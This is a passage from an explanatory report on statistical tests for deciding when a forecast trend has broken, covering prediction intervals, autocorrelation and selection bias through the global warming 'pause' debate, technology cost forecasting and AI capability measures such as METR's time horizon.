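# Statistical tests for deciding when a forecast trend has broken, applied to AI capabilities

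## What it takes to show that a projected trend is wrong

A trend projection assumes that something will keep growing at its past rate. Engineers have projected the number of transistors on a chip this way for decades, and researchers now do the same for the abilities of AI systems. Sooner or later, an observation falls off the projected line. This may be chance, since real data scatter around even a steady trend. It may be a delay, after which growth resumes at its old pace. Or it may be a trend break, which is a lasting change in the slope of the series. Statisticians have tests for telling these apart, most of them developed in fields with longer records than AI has. The tests work the same way for slowdowns and accelerations, either of which would make a projection of constant growth wrong.

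Arguments about a missed projection often go wrong before anyone runs a statistical test, because the two sides are answering different questions. In *The 'pause' in global warming in historical context*, a review of the supposed pause after 1998, Lewandowsky, Cowtan and colleagues (2018) distinguish three questions: whether warming has stopped, so that the slope is zero; whether the slope has changed from its long-run value; and whether observations have left the range that climate models projected. They criticize researchers for often conflating these questions, and point out that temperatures could fall short of the models' projections while warming continued unabated.

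### One series, three answers

An invented series shows how the answers differ. An index is measured once a year, and its first eight values are 105, 107, 111, 117, 121, 123, 127 and 133. At the end of year 8, a forecaster fits a straight line by least squares, which means choosing the intercept and slope that minimize the sum of the squared residuals (the gaps between the observations and the line). The result is 100 + 4t, where t is the year, and every observation lies exactly one point above or below it. The forecaster extends the line for four years and draws a band around it that should contain a new observation 95% of the time.

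| Year | Projected | 95% band | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 136 | 132.4 to 139.6 | 131 |
| 10 | 140 | 136.2 to 143.8 | 133 |
| 11 | 144 | 139.9 to 148.1 | 137 |
| 12 | 148 | 143.6 to 152.4 | 143 |

The index is still growing after year 8, since a line through years 9 to 12 rises by 4 points a year, the same slope as before. Yet all four observations lie below the projected range. A journalist who noticed that the index was 133 in both year 8 and year 10 could accurately report two years without progress.

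In the reverse case, the slope changes but the series stays inside its projected range. If growth really had slowed from 4 points a year to 3 after year 8, with the same scatter, the observations would be 136, 137, 140 and 145, all inside the band.

### Slopes, significance and the claim that growth has stopped

The slope of 4 is an estimate from eight noisy points. Its standard error measures how far such estimates would typically scatter if the same process ran again:

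standard error of the slope = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

Here s is the typical size of a residual (the square root of the summed squared residuals divided by n − 2), t̄ is the average date, and the sum measures how spread out the dates are. For the first eight years, the standard error is 1.15 / √42, or 0.18. With eight points, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.45 standard errors on either side of the estimated slope, from 3.6 to 4.4. With yearly data, the sum under the root is 42 for eight years but 5 for four, so halving the window nearly triples the standard error even if the noise stays the same.

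A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim under test. Here the null is usually that the projected trend still holds, though people asking whether growth has stopped use a slope of zero instead. The analyst then computes a P value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines this as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption of the model, including the null, were correct. By convention, a P value of 0.05 or less counts as significant. The analyst is supposed to fix that cut-off before seeing the data. If all the assumptions hold, the cut-off is also the false alarm rate, which is how often the test declares a break when there is none.

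As Greenland and colleagues stress, a small P value shows that the data would be unusual if the null and all the model's other assumptions held, but it doesn't show which of these is wrong. The null may be false, the residuals may depend on one another (autocorrelation), or somebody may have picked this analysis out of several because of its result. The P value is also not the probability that the null is true, although people often read it that way.

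Suppose a sceptic tests the invented index after year 11, starting from its recent high in year 8. The four values are 133, 131, 133 and 137. Their slope is 1.4 points a year, which is not significantly above zero (P = 0.28) but is not significantly different from the old slope of 4 either (P = 0.11). The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 5.5, so the data are compatible with a stop, with unchanged growth and even with an acceleration. The test is also biased, because the sceptic chose the starting year for being high. Lewandowsky and colleagues call this selection bias, which means picking out a trend because it is low and then testing it as if it had not been selected that way.

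Medical researchers have made the same mistake. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the reported sample size calculation had called for 1,800. If the difference that doctors cared about had been real, the trial would have had a 5% chance of finding it statistically significant. The trialists concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. To show that growth has stopped or nearly stopped, an analyst needs a confidence interval whose upper end is below any growth rate that would matter, not just a P value above 0.05.

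That trial lacked power, which is how often a test detects a real effect of a given size. Power depends heavily on the size of the break. Suppose the invented index has four years of new data, with year 9 fixed beforehand as the possible breakpoint (the date at which the slope is assumed to change). A test at the 5% level would detect a halving of the slope about 85% of the time. It would detect a fall from 4 to 3 only about a third of the time, even though this series has far less noise than most real ones.

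A related error is to conclude that growth slowed because it was statistically significant before some date and not after it. Greenland and colleagues describe two trials that both find a difference of exactly 3, with standard errors of 1 and 2. The P values are 0.003 and 0.13, even though the estimated differences are identical. Anyone who claims that the slope changed has to estimate the change and put an interval around it.

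Results that are not significant individually can also be significant when combined. Greenland and colleagues calculate that five independent studies with P = 0.10 each have a combined P of 0.01. So a set of indicators that each show a non-significant slowdown may be decent evidence of one. The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests if the indicators all measure the same few AI models and therefore share their errors.

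### Where the next observation should fall

A confidence interval for the slope gives no range for next year's value. For that the forecaster needs a prediction interval, which Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a course text on straight-line regression, gives as

predicted value ± multiplier × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

The last two terms under the root come from uncertainty about the line's position, and their sum grows as the forecast date moves away from the middle of the data. The leading 1 comes from the scatter of single observations around the line. More data reduce the uncertainty about the line but not the scatter. Without the leading 1, the formula gives the confidence interval for the line itself, which is always narrower than the interval for a new observation. In the invented index at year 12, the line is uncertain by 3.4 points either way and a new observation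 by 4.4. The gap is far larger in Penn State's example of skin cancer deaths by latitude, where the interval for the average death rate at 40 degrees north is 145 to 156 per 10 million people, while the interval for any one place there is 111 to 189.

Judging a new observation by the narrower interval therefore produces false alarms. So does expecting a new slope estimate to fall inside the interval around an old one. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even if nothing has changed and both estimates are equally precise, the second falls inside the first one's 95% interval only 83% of the time. Climate researchers had a similar problem when they compared observed temperatures with the average of many model runs. Averaging cancels out each run's natural variability, the fluctuation that a process produces while its underlying trend is unchanged. Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that the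 real climate is a single run, so nobody should expect it to track the average.

The Penn State text restricts the formula to dates inside the range of the data, and a forecast always lies outside that range. This is less of a problem for a test than it seems, because the null hypothesis is that the line continues, and the band shows where observations should fall if it does.

### Temporary departures, level shifts and trend breaks

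Once a series has left its band, a forecaster has to work out what kind of change took it there. A time-series lecture from the University of North Carolina describes a scheme that goes back to the statisticians Chen and Liu. An event adds an amount ω to the series, and k periods later ω × δᵏ remains. If δ is 0, the event affects only one observation. If δ is between 0 and 1, the effect fades and the series returns to its old line. If δ is 1, the effect is permanent, and the result is a level shift, a one-off jump or drop after which the old slope continues. In a trend break, by contrast, the gap between the series and its old line keeps growing.

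Segmented regression estimates the jump and the change of slope together. In the form that Cochrane's *Introduction to analysis and meta analysis of ITS studies with continuous outcomes* uses, the equation is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Iₜ + β₃(t − T)Iₜ + εₜ

where T is the date of the interruption, Iₜ is 0 before it and 1 from then on, and εₜ is the residual. β₁ is the old slope, β₂ the level shift and β₃ the change in slope. Counting time from the interruption in the last term matters: if an analyst counts from the start of the series instead, β₂ becomes the gap between the two lines at time zero, which may be nothing like the jump at the break.

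For the invented index, with T at year 9, β₂ is −6 and β₃ is 0. At 4 points a year, a drop of 6 points delays every later milestone by a year and a half. Under a trend break, the delay is longer for later milestones. If the slope ratio (the growth rate after the breakpoint divided by the rate before it) is three quarters, a milestone that the old trend put 12 years away takes 16 years.

After year 9 alone, the index was 5 points below its line, and nobody could have told whether this was a bad year, a permanent drop or the start of a slowdown. In *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) advise analysts to choose between a level change and a slope change beforehand, from knowledge of the mechanism, rather than try several shapes and keep the one that fits best. Choosing from the data makes it more likely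 that a random fluctuation will be mistaken for an effect. They also note that power is greatest when equal numbers of observations lie before and after the break, so a break is hardest to establish soon after it happens. Their worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which has a known start date of 10 January 2005. AI forecasters usually have no such date for the break they are testing.

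### Exponential growth and two AI series

Many projected quantities grow by a constant percentage rather than a constant amount. On an ordinary scale such a series curves upwards, so a test for a change of slope would find acceleration even when the growth rate is constant. Taking logarithms removes the problem. If a quantity doubles every d years, then y = a × 2^(t/d), and log₂ y = log₂ a + t/d, which is a straight line with slope 1/d. The line becomes flatter if growth slows and steeper if it accelerates. Logarithms also make errors comparable, since an error of a factor of two is the same distance at any height on the chart.

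The time horizon is a series of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the evaluation organisation METR, defines it as the length of task that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs.

Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the time horizon on release date and found a doubling every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Because growth compounds, the uncertainty widens over time. Over three years, the time horizon would grow about 39-fold at the central estimate, and about 24-fold or 97-fold at the ends of the interval. They also found that o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025, lay above the long-run line with P = 0.006. This result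 is relevant to whether the series had left its projected range. They took it as a hint that the trend had become faster, and one model's residual can't support a much stronger conclusion.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), made by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on 41 benchmarks into a single number for each AI model. The units are arbitrary (Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so only relative changes in slope are meaningful. Epoch AI built the scale to be linear, so it needs no logarithm. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon.

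### What a projection has to state in advance

A projection can be refuted only if its author has said beforehand what would refute it. This requires specifying the series, the expected path, the error band, the date by which the projection is to be judged (its horizon), and the decision rule.

A projection should name the version of the series it uses, or say how to convert between versions, because maintainers keep revising these series. Epoch AI fits the ECI jointly to all its data, so a model's score can change when someone tests a different model. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and changed the definitions or human time estimates of dozens of others. A projection should also say which models count. Most AI trends follow the frontier series, which includes only models that set a record when released, so a run of releases that set no record leaves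 the series flat but doesn't lower it.

The expected path needs a starting point as well as a slope, because otherwise its author can absorb any level shift by redrawing the line from the latest observation. The error band should be a prediction interval that accounts for measurement error and natural variability as well as uncertainty about the slope. The projection also has to be judged while the test suite can still measure capabilities reliably. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If a projection passes 16 hours next year, that suite can't test it then, and a plateau there could come from the tasks rather than the models.

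The decision rule determines from the observations whether the projection has failed. Its author should be able to state its false alarm rate and its power to detect a break large enough to matter. The rule should also specify how often it will be applied, because each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. For the invented index, the forecaster might have written in year 8 that the projection fails if two observations in a row fall outside the 95% band on the same side. By that rule the projection failed in year 10, though the slope never changed. If the forecaster's claim was about the growth rate, the rule should have been about the slope, with the projection failing if the 95% interval for β₃ excludes zero after year 12. By that rule, the projection does not fail on the same twelve observations.

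## The disputed pause in global warming

In 1998 a strong El Niño, the warm phase of an irregular cycle in the tropical Pacific, raised the Earth's average surface temperature to a record high. Temperatures then rose only slowly for more than a decade, and around 2009 climate scientists began to write papers about a "pause" or "hiatus" in global warming. Many of these papers started from the claim that the surface had not warmed since about 1998, although greenhouse gases had kept rising. Risbey, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2018), in *A fluctuation in surface temperature in historical context*, found 224 peer-reviewed articles up to 2016 that mentioned a pause in the title or abstract.

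Some researchers took the slow warming as evidence against the projections. In its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, compared 114 model runs with the British temperature record HadCRUT4. As Lewandowsky and colleagues recount, 111 of the runs showed faster warming than the observations between 1998 and 2012. If the models overestimated the effect of greenhouse gases, governments could meet their climate targets with smaller cuts in emissions. What could be inferred from about 15 annual values therefore mattered for climate policy.

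### Why warm and cool years come in runs

The formula for a slope's standard error in the previous section assumes that the residuals are independent of one another. Temperature residuals are not, partly because the ocean stores heat and releases it slowly. The simplest description of this dependence is the first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1):

εₜ = r εₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here εₜ is this year's residual, r is the correlation between neighbouring years, and uₜ is a new shock that doesn't depend on any earlier one. With r = 0.5, if one year is 0.2°C above the trend, the next will be 0.1°C above it on average, and the year after that 0.05°C. Residuals k years apart have a correlation of rᵏ.

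Averaging such data cancels less noise than averaging independent data, since each value partly repeats the one before. In a long series, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …), which sums to (1 + r)/(1 − r). The effect is the same as having fewer observations:

effective sample size = n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

Fifteen annual values with r = 0.5 therefore carry as much information as 15 × 0.5/1.5 = 5 independent ones. The slope's standard error grows by a factor of √((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which here is √3, or about 1.73. An analyst who ignores this and tests at the 5% level will find a "significant" trend in trendless data about a quarter of the time.

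An r of 0.5 is not an extreme choice. Imbers, Lopez and colleagues (2014) estimated r at 0.53, with a range of 0.25 to 0.70, for annual global temperatures between 1850 and 2005. Their estimate, in *Sensitivity of climate change detection and attribution*, allowed for the effects of greenhouse gases, sulphate pollution, volcanoes and the Sun.

Suppose temperatures scatter by 0.1°C around a steady warming of 0.18°C a decade, about the average rate since the 1970s. The standard error of a 15-year slope is 0.06°C a decade by the ordinary formula and 0.10°C after the correction. Most 15-year trends would then lie between zero and nearly 0.4°C a decade, even with no change in the underlying rate. A flat 15-year trend would be only slightly unusual under these assumptions.

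### How many years a verdict takes

The same reasoning gives the length of record that an analyst needs. The formula comes from Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, who worked on environmental data:

n* = [(3.3σ / |ω|) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

n* is in years, ω is the trend per year, σ is the standard deviation of the monthly residuals, and φ is the correlation between one month's residual and the next. The 3.3 is the sum of the 2 standard errors that a trend needs for significance at the 5% level and the further 1.3 that give it a 90% chance of reaching that level. The exponent is 2/3 because the slope's standard error is inversely proportional to the length of the record to the power 3/2. An analyst with annual data has to enter the σ and φ of the annual residuals and multiply the result by about 2.3, the cube root of 12.

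With monthly noise of 0.12°C, φ = 0.8 and warming of 0.018°C a year, it takes n* = 16 years to detect any warming at all. Without autocorrelation it would take 8. A change in the rate is usually smaller than the rate itself, so it takes longer to detect. If the rate halves, ω is 0.009 and n* rises to 26 years, even if the analyst knows the old rate exactly. If the rate falls by a third, n* is 34 years. A 15-year window therefore had little power to detect a moderate slowdown, and a non-significant result from one is weak evidence that warming kept its old pace.

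Santer, Mears and colleagues (2011), in *Separating signal and noise in atmospheric temperature changes*, reached a similar figure, concluding that identifying the human effect takes at least 17 years of data. They compared satellite measurements with climate models over periods of 10 to 32 years. According to a summary of the paper, the ratio of the warming signal to natural noise was below 1 for 10-year trends and above 3.9 for 32-year trends. Simulations with rising greenhouse gases contained many 10-year periods with little warming. The result applies to the lower troposphere, the bottom layer of the atmosphere, though climate researchers have since used a similar figure for the surface. It is a minimum for detecting warming, not the time after which a slowdown would become visible.

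### Short memory and long memory

Both formulas depend on the first-order model, in which the correlation between residuals declines exponentially with the time gap. With r at 0.53, residuals ten years apart have a correlation of about 0.002. Imbers and colleagues also fitted a long-memory model, fractionally differenced noise, in which the correlation declines more slowly, as a power of the time gap. At their best estimate of its memory parameter (d = 0.43), the correlation after ten years is still about 0.55, and it would take longer than the 156 years of their record to fall to 37% of its initial value.

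The short-memory and long-memory noise models fitted the temperature record equally well. They lead to different verdicts because long-memory noise can stay above or below the trend for decades without any outside cause, which makes a given trend less statistically significant and a break harder to establish. Imbers and colleagues required the greenhouse signal to exceed zero by 2.22 standard errors under short memory and 2.45 under long memory, and it passed both thresholds comfortably. Whether they could detect the effect of sulphate pollution depended on the noise model.

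Part of the disagreement comes from how analysts model the trend rather than the noise. Poppick, Moyer and Stein (2016), in *Estimating trends in the global mean temperature record*, point out that many arguments for long memory rely on a straight-line trend over periods as long as a century. Warming was not linear over such periods, so a straight line leaves a slow bend in the residuals that looks like long memory. When they calculated the trend from greenhouse gases and other known influences instead, the slow variability in the residuals was much smaller. They don't claim to have ruled out long memory, and 136 annual values are too few to do so. But their result means that an analyst who fits the wrong trend will overestimate natural variability and may dismiss a real break as noise.

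### Testing whether warming stopped or slowed

Rajaratnam, Romano and colleagues (2015), in *Debunking the climate hiatus*, translated the claims about a pause into four hypotheses and tested them on NASA's temperature record, GISTEMP. The first null hypothesis was a slope of zero in 1998–2013, meaning that warming had stopped. The second was that the slope in those years was no lower than in 1950–1997. They tested each one several times, with progressively weaker assumptions about autocorrelation, and obtained these P values:

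| Treatment of autocorrelation | Null: no warming in 1998–2013 | Null: no slowdown since 1950–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.102 | 0.210 |
| First-order model | 0.075 | not used |
| Block bootstrap | 0.019 | 0.323 |
| Subsampling | not used | 0.394 |

The block bootstrap needs no formula for the noise. It cuts the residuals into blocks of neighbouring years, joins randomly drawn blocks into many artificial series, and measures how much the slope varies among them. Subsampling compares the 1998–2013 slope with the slopes of the 33 sixteen-year windows between 1950 and 1997. A P value of 0.394 corresponds to 13 of those windows having a slope at least as low.

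Rajaratnam and colleagues overstated the case when they took the first column as "overwhelming evidence" that warming had not stopped. Allowing for positive autocorrelation should normally weaken the evidence for a trend, yet here the P value fell with each more elaborate method, and only the block bootstrap brought it below 0.05. Poppick and colleagues discuss this use of the block bootstrap. A block has to be long compared with the time over which the noise stays correlated but short compared with the whole record, and 16 annual values are too few for both. Poppick and colleagues generated artificial series with no trend and tested them with five methods. In the shortest series, the block bootstrap gave the most false alarms, even more than a test that ignored autocorrelation. The block bootstrap's P value of 0.019 for the real record is therefore probably too low, and the years 1998–2013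 on their own leave some doubt about whether the slope was above zero.

The second column has a different problem. Rajaratnam and colleagues say that their analysis "clearly rejects" the idea of a smaller trend after 1998, but their P values of 0.21 to 0.39, under the null hypothesis of no slowdown, mean only that they failed to detect one. With so little power, treating that result as evidence against a slowdown repeats the mistake that Altman and Bland described in a medical trial.

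Their paper is more convincing on how much the choice of 1998 mattered. In the third test, they asked whether average temperature had changed from its 1998 level. Using the observed value for 1998 as that level, they found a significant decrease. Using the value of the 1950–1997 trend line in 1998, they found a significant increase. Once they allowed for the uncertainty in the observed 1998 value, the decrease was no longer significant. Similarly, moving the start of the zero-slope test to 1999 or 2000 lowered the P value to 0.005 or 0.017. (The fourth test compared year-to-year changes before and after 1998 and found no difference that survived a change of start year.)

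### Picking the start date after seeing the data

Of the 224 articles Risbey and colleagues found, 90 gave enough detail to reconstruct the supposed pause. Its start year ranged from 1995 to 2004 and its duration from about 10 to 20 years. The articles rarely gave a statistical reason for choosing these periods, which had a low trend in common.

Lewandowsky and colleagues measured how much this kind of choice inflates the false alarm rate. They generated 1,000 artificial histories in which temperature departed from the models' expectation only through natural variability. They then drew one history at random, picked a 15-year trend from it, and compared that trend with those over the same years in all the other histories, repeating this 100 times. When they picked the 15 years at random, the trend was significantly low about 5% of the time, as it should be. When they picked the lowest trend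 in the history, it was significantly low nearly half the time. Such hand-picked periods were common in the 50 articles they reviewed on the gap between models and observations, where 54% of the reported trends were the lowest of their length since modern warming began.

If a trend was hand-picked, a fair test compares it with other hand-picked trends. Risbey and colleagues fitted a line to the years from about 1970 up to the start of each supposed pause. They then simulated 1,000 series with that slope throughout and random noise of the observed size. For each supposed pause, they counted how many simulated series contained a lower trend of the same length anywhere. They called the pause unusual if fewer than 5% did. They also tried noise with first-order autocorrelation, which made almost no difference.

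They ran the test on both the data available to researchers at the time and later versions, because the records had changed a great deal. HadCRUT3, the British series in use until 2012, covered 82% of the globe and missed much of the fast-warming Arctic. It also had a cool bias because buoys were replacing ships as the source of sea temperatures. An analyst using HadCRUT3 in early 2012 would have found slight cooling since 1998, but would have found warming a few months later using its successor, HadCRUT4.

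Even in the old data, the only unusual trends were over a few periods of 13, 14 and 16 years in the historical HadCRUT series, for which just 4% to 5% of simulations contained a lower trend. With the later version of HadCRUT, that share never fell below 8%, and in both versions of GISTEMP the slow trends were common. Researchers at the time also had reasons to distrust HadCRUT3, since others had described both the Arctic gap and the buoy bias by 2008, before most of the pause literature appeared.

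The estimated slope also depends on whether the new trend line has to meet the old one. Most of the pause papers fitted a separate line to the years from 1998 on, which allowed it to start well above the end of the earlier line. Risbey and colleagues call this a broken trend. In segmented regression terms, it combines a level shift with a change of slope, so reporting only the flat slope leaves out the jump in temperature that preceded it. A continuous trend, in which the two lines must meet in 1998, gives a higher later slope. Broken trends since 1998 were near zero in HadCRUT3 for end years from 2008 to 2012, whereas continuous trends stayed above 0.1°C a decade in every dataset and every year. Rejecting a slope of zero took 17 years of data with broken trends and 12 with continuous trends. In the simulations with continuous trends, at least 10% of series always contained a lower trend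 than the supposed pause.

Continuity is also an assumption, and it holds only if nothing caused a lasting jump in temperature. Risbey and colleagues reply that papers on the pause rarely proposed a physical cause for such a jump. A more serious objection is that correcting for a hand-picked date reduces the test's power to detect a real slowdown. The slowdown must stand out from all the slow periods that chance could have produced in four decades, and a moderate one lasting 15 years usually won't. An analyst can avoid this loss of power only by fixing the date beforehand or taking it from outside evidence, such as a known change in emissions.

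Another way to avoid choosing a date is to estimate it from the data. Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell (2015), in *Change points of global temperature*, fitted connected line segments to the global records and estimated where the slope changed. They needed three changes to describe the whole record, the last around 1970. Risbey and colleagues repeated the search on their own datasets and found the last change in 1970 or 1974. These results are good evidence against a large break around 1998, though a small one could still have escaped detection.

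### What model runs reveal about natural variability

The real climate has only one history, so observations alone give a poor idea of what else could have happened. Climate researchers therefore run models many times with the same greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and solar output. El Niños occur at different times in each run. The average of the runs estimates the forced response, which is the part caused by those outside influences. The spread around the average estimates natural variability, plus differences between models if researchers use more than one.

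Lewandowsky and colleagues averaged 84 model runs, giving each model equal weight, and subtracted the average from the observed temperatures since 1880. They then chose the autoregressive noise model that best fitted the remainder and used it to generate their 1,000 artificial histories. An observed trend counts as a failure of the projections if fewer than 5% of the artificial trends are lower. Once they corrected for the hand-picked period, no trend of ten years or more met this criterion at any time between 2007 and 2016. Without the correction, some did from 2011 to 2013, and 31 of the 50 articles examined a period that ended in one of those three years.

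Their method somewhat favours the models. Any error in the models' response to greenhouse gases ends up in the remainder, which feeds into the estimate of natural variability, so the error widens the range of acceptable trends. This doesn't explain away several other comparisons, which showed that the original gap was partly an artefact. The observations combined air temperatures over land with water temperatures over the ocean, but researchers had compared them with simulated air temperatures everywhere. Processing the model output in the same way as the observations removed about a quarter of the gap in 2009–2013. The model runs had also assumed more solar output and less volcanic dust after 1998 than actually occurred. With both corrections and the latest temperature data, the gap disappeared.

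The measurements of the Sun and of volcanic dust are independent of the temperature record, although researchers may have looked for these errors only because the projection had missed. They might have found errors in the opposite direction if temperatures had been higher than projected. If the inputs were wrong, the miss is weak evidence about how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, but it still shows that the published forecast, inputs included, was too warm for those years.

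### Taking out El Niño, volcanoes and the Sun

If an analyst knows the causes of some of the fluctuation, there is no need to treat all of it as noise. Foster and Rahmstorf (2011), in *Global temperature evolution 1979–2010*, used a regression of roughly this form:

Tₜ = a + bt + c₁Eₜ + c₂Vₜ + c₃Sₜ + εₜ

E is an index of El Niño, V is the amount of volcanic dust in the upper atmosphere, and S is solar output. Each has a delay because temperature takes some months to respond. Subtracting the three estimated effects leaves an adjusted series with the same long-run trend and much smaller residuals. In all five temperature records examined, the adjusted series rose at a steady rate throughout, including after 1998.

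Adjustment makes the test more sensitive because, in the Weatherhead formula, the required record length n* is proportional to σ^(2/3), where σ measures the noise. Halving the noise shortens the required record by 37%, for instance from 26 years to about 16. Adjustment also reduces the influence of a start date such as 1998, because it removes most of that year's El Niño warmth.

Climate modellers have done something similar by selecting runs. Each model's El Niños occur at random times, but in a large ensemble a few runs match the real Pacific by chance. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite two studies from 2014 in which the gap between models and observations shrank greatly or vanished when researchers kept only those runs. In another study, the few runs that reproduced the slow warming after 2000 projected as much warming by the end of the century as the rest, so forecasters could infer little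 about long-term warming from the slow years.

Researchers who make this adjustment choose the index, the delay and the period, which gives them room to obtain the result they expect. The method also works only if the disturbance is separate from the trend. If greenhouse warming changed how often the Pacific is in its cool phase, the regression would subtract part of the warming trend along with the noise.

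### The case for a real slowdown

The best-known defence of the slowdown came from mainstream climate scientists. In *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*, Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues (2016) objected to the baseline periods others had used. The planet warmed little between 1950 and the early 1970s, so including those decades, as Rajaratnam and colleagues did with their 1950–1997 baseline, makes the average warming rate too low for later years to look slow by comparison. Fyfe and colleagues argued that the baseline should start in 1972, and found that the 2001–2014 trend was significantly smaller than the trend in that baseline.

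The point about the baseline is right, and the search for slope changes supports it, since the last change it found was around 1970. There is also physical evidence for a slowdown. The cool phase of the Pacific, a slightly weaker Sun and more volcanic dust all lowered temperatures in the early 2000s. Defenders of the models used these same influences to explain why observations fell short of the projections, so it would be odd for them to deny that there was less warming.

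Risbey and colleagues reply that they too started their baseline in the early 1970s and still found nothing unusual. They also say it is unclear whether Fyfe and colleagues tested for continuous trends or corrected for having picked 2001 after seeing the data. Another review, published in 2017, concluded that whether there was a slowdown depends on the period, the dataset and the hypothesis. Risbey and colleagues reject this because they consider the choices that produce a slowdown worse than the ones that don't.

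The dispute is partly about words. Michael Mann, then a climatologist at Pennsylvania State University, co-wrote both the paper by Fyfe and colleagues and the review by Lewandowsky and colleagues. Surface warming can be slower than average for a decade because of the Pacific while the trend caused by greenhouse gases stays the same. The causes of such a temporary departure can be worth studying even if a significance test can't distinguish it from chance. The stronger claim, that the trend had broken, would have implied less warming in later decades and has much less support. No test that allowed for the choice of dates found a break, and by 2018 decadal trends were again above the long-run rate.

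### Whether warming has accelerated

After record heat in 2023 and 2024, some climate scientists, including James Hansen, argued that warming had sped up, partly because cleaner ship fuel and other pollution controls had removed particles that reflect sunlight. Testing for an acceleration involves the same difficulties as testing for a slowdown. El Niño helped to warm both years, so a trend estimated over a window that ends there is biased upwards, just as one that starts in 1998 is biased downwards.

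Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, searched four temperature records from 1850 to 2023 for changes of slope, allowing for autocorrelation. They found none after the 1970s in most of the records. Unlike most authors in the pause debate, they also calculated how large a change they could have detected. The warming rate would have had to rise by at least 55%, from 0.18°C a decade to about 0.28°C. Their result is therefore compatible with steady warming, but also with a rise in the warming rate of a third or even a half.

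Foster and Rahmstorf came to a different conclusion in *Global warming has accelerated significantly*, first released as a preprint in 2025. They again removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the Sun. In the adjusted data, temperature rose faster after 2015 than in any previous ten-year period since 1945, and the acceleration was statistically significant. Both men also co-wrote the paper by Risbey and colleagues that found no evidence of a pause in the earlier period.

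The two results are compatible. Beaulieu and colleagues tested the raw temperatures and could have missed a moderate acceleration. Foster and Rahmstorf reduced the noise enough to find one, if their adjustments are right. El Niño alone probably doesn't explain their result, because they subtracted its estimated effect. But an error in that estimate would matter more than usual, because the result depends mostly on the years at the end of the series. Several more years of raw temperatures, including some with the Pacific in its cool phase, would provide a check that doesn't depend on the adjustment.

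## Moore's law and falling technology costs

The tests in the climate debate assume that temperatures return to their trend line after a disturbance. An El Niño warms the surface for a year or two, and then the extra heat escapes. Computer chip and solar panel prices have no similar mechanism to return them to their old path. If an industry loses a year to a factory problem, it may resume from where it stopped. Whether a deviation counts as a break therefore depends on whether the analyst expects a return to the trend line.

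### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost and μ its average change per year, which is negative when the cost is falling. A trend-stationary series scatters around a fixed line:

yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

The residual eₜ may be autocorrelated, as in the temperature records, but its effect fades and the line stays where it was. A random walk with drift has no fixed line, because each value starts from the previous one:

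yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

After t years, the series has moved by μt plus the sum of the shocks, n₁ + n₂ + … + nₜ. Each shock is permanent, so it acts as a small level shift. The first-order autoregressive model becomes a random walk when r, the correlation between neighbouring residuals, reaches 1.

Suppose an index that normally gains 4 points a year ends one year 5 points below its trend line. If the index is trend-stationary with independent residuals, it should gain 9 points the next year, the usual 4 plus the missing 5. If it is a random walk with drift, it should gain only the usual 4, and the best forecast stays 5 points below the old line permanently. The random walk returns to that line only if favourable shocks happen to follow. A shortfall that lasts for years is therefore evidence of a level shift or a trend break in a trend-stationary series, but is not unusual in a random walk. A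 trend break in a random walk is a change in the drift μ, so the analyst has to look for it in the yearly changes.

### Why the error band widens

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) used the random walk to forecast technology costs. The method averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, then projects that drift τ years ahead from the latest value. On average this gave better forecasts than fitting a line, especially over short horizons.

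The forecast error has two parts. New shocks accumulate, and if they are independent with variance σ² each, τ of them have a combined variance of τσ². The estimated drift is also uncertain. As an average of m noisy changes, it has a variance of σ²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies that variance by τ². The sum is

forecast-error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

With ten past changes (m = 10) and a forecast five years ahead (τ = 5), the variance is σ²(5 + 25/10) = 7.5σ², and the standard deviation is 2.7σ. One year ahead the variance is only 1.1σ², and ten years ahead it is 20σ², half of which comes from the uncertain drift. Even if the drift were known exactly, the first term would grow with τ and the band would keep widening, whereas the band around a fixed line with a known slope eventually stops widening. In practice forecasters must also estimate σ from the data, which widens the band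 further when m is small.

In the invented index from the start of the report, the yearly changes across the first eight values average 4 points, with a standard deviation of 1.6. A random-walk forecast starts from the last value, 133, and its 95% band soon becomes much wider than the band around the fitted line.

| Year | Band around the line | Band for a random walk | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
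| 9 | 132.4 to 139.6 | 132.7 to 141.3 | 131 |
| 10 | 136.2 to 143.8 | 134.6 to 147.4 | 133 |
| 11 | 139.9 to 148.1 | 136.7 to 153.3 | 137 |
| 12 | 143.6 to 152.4 | 139.0 to 159.0 | 143 |

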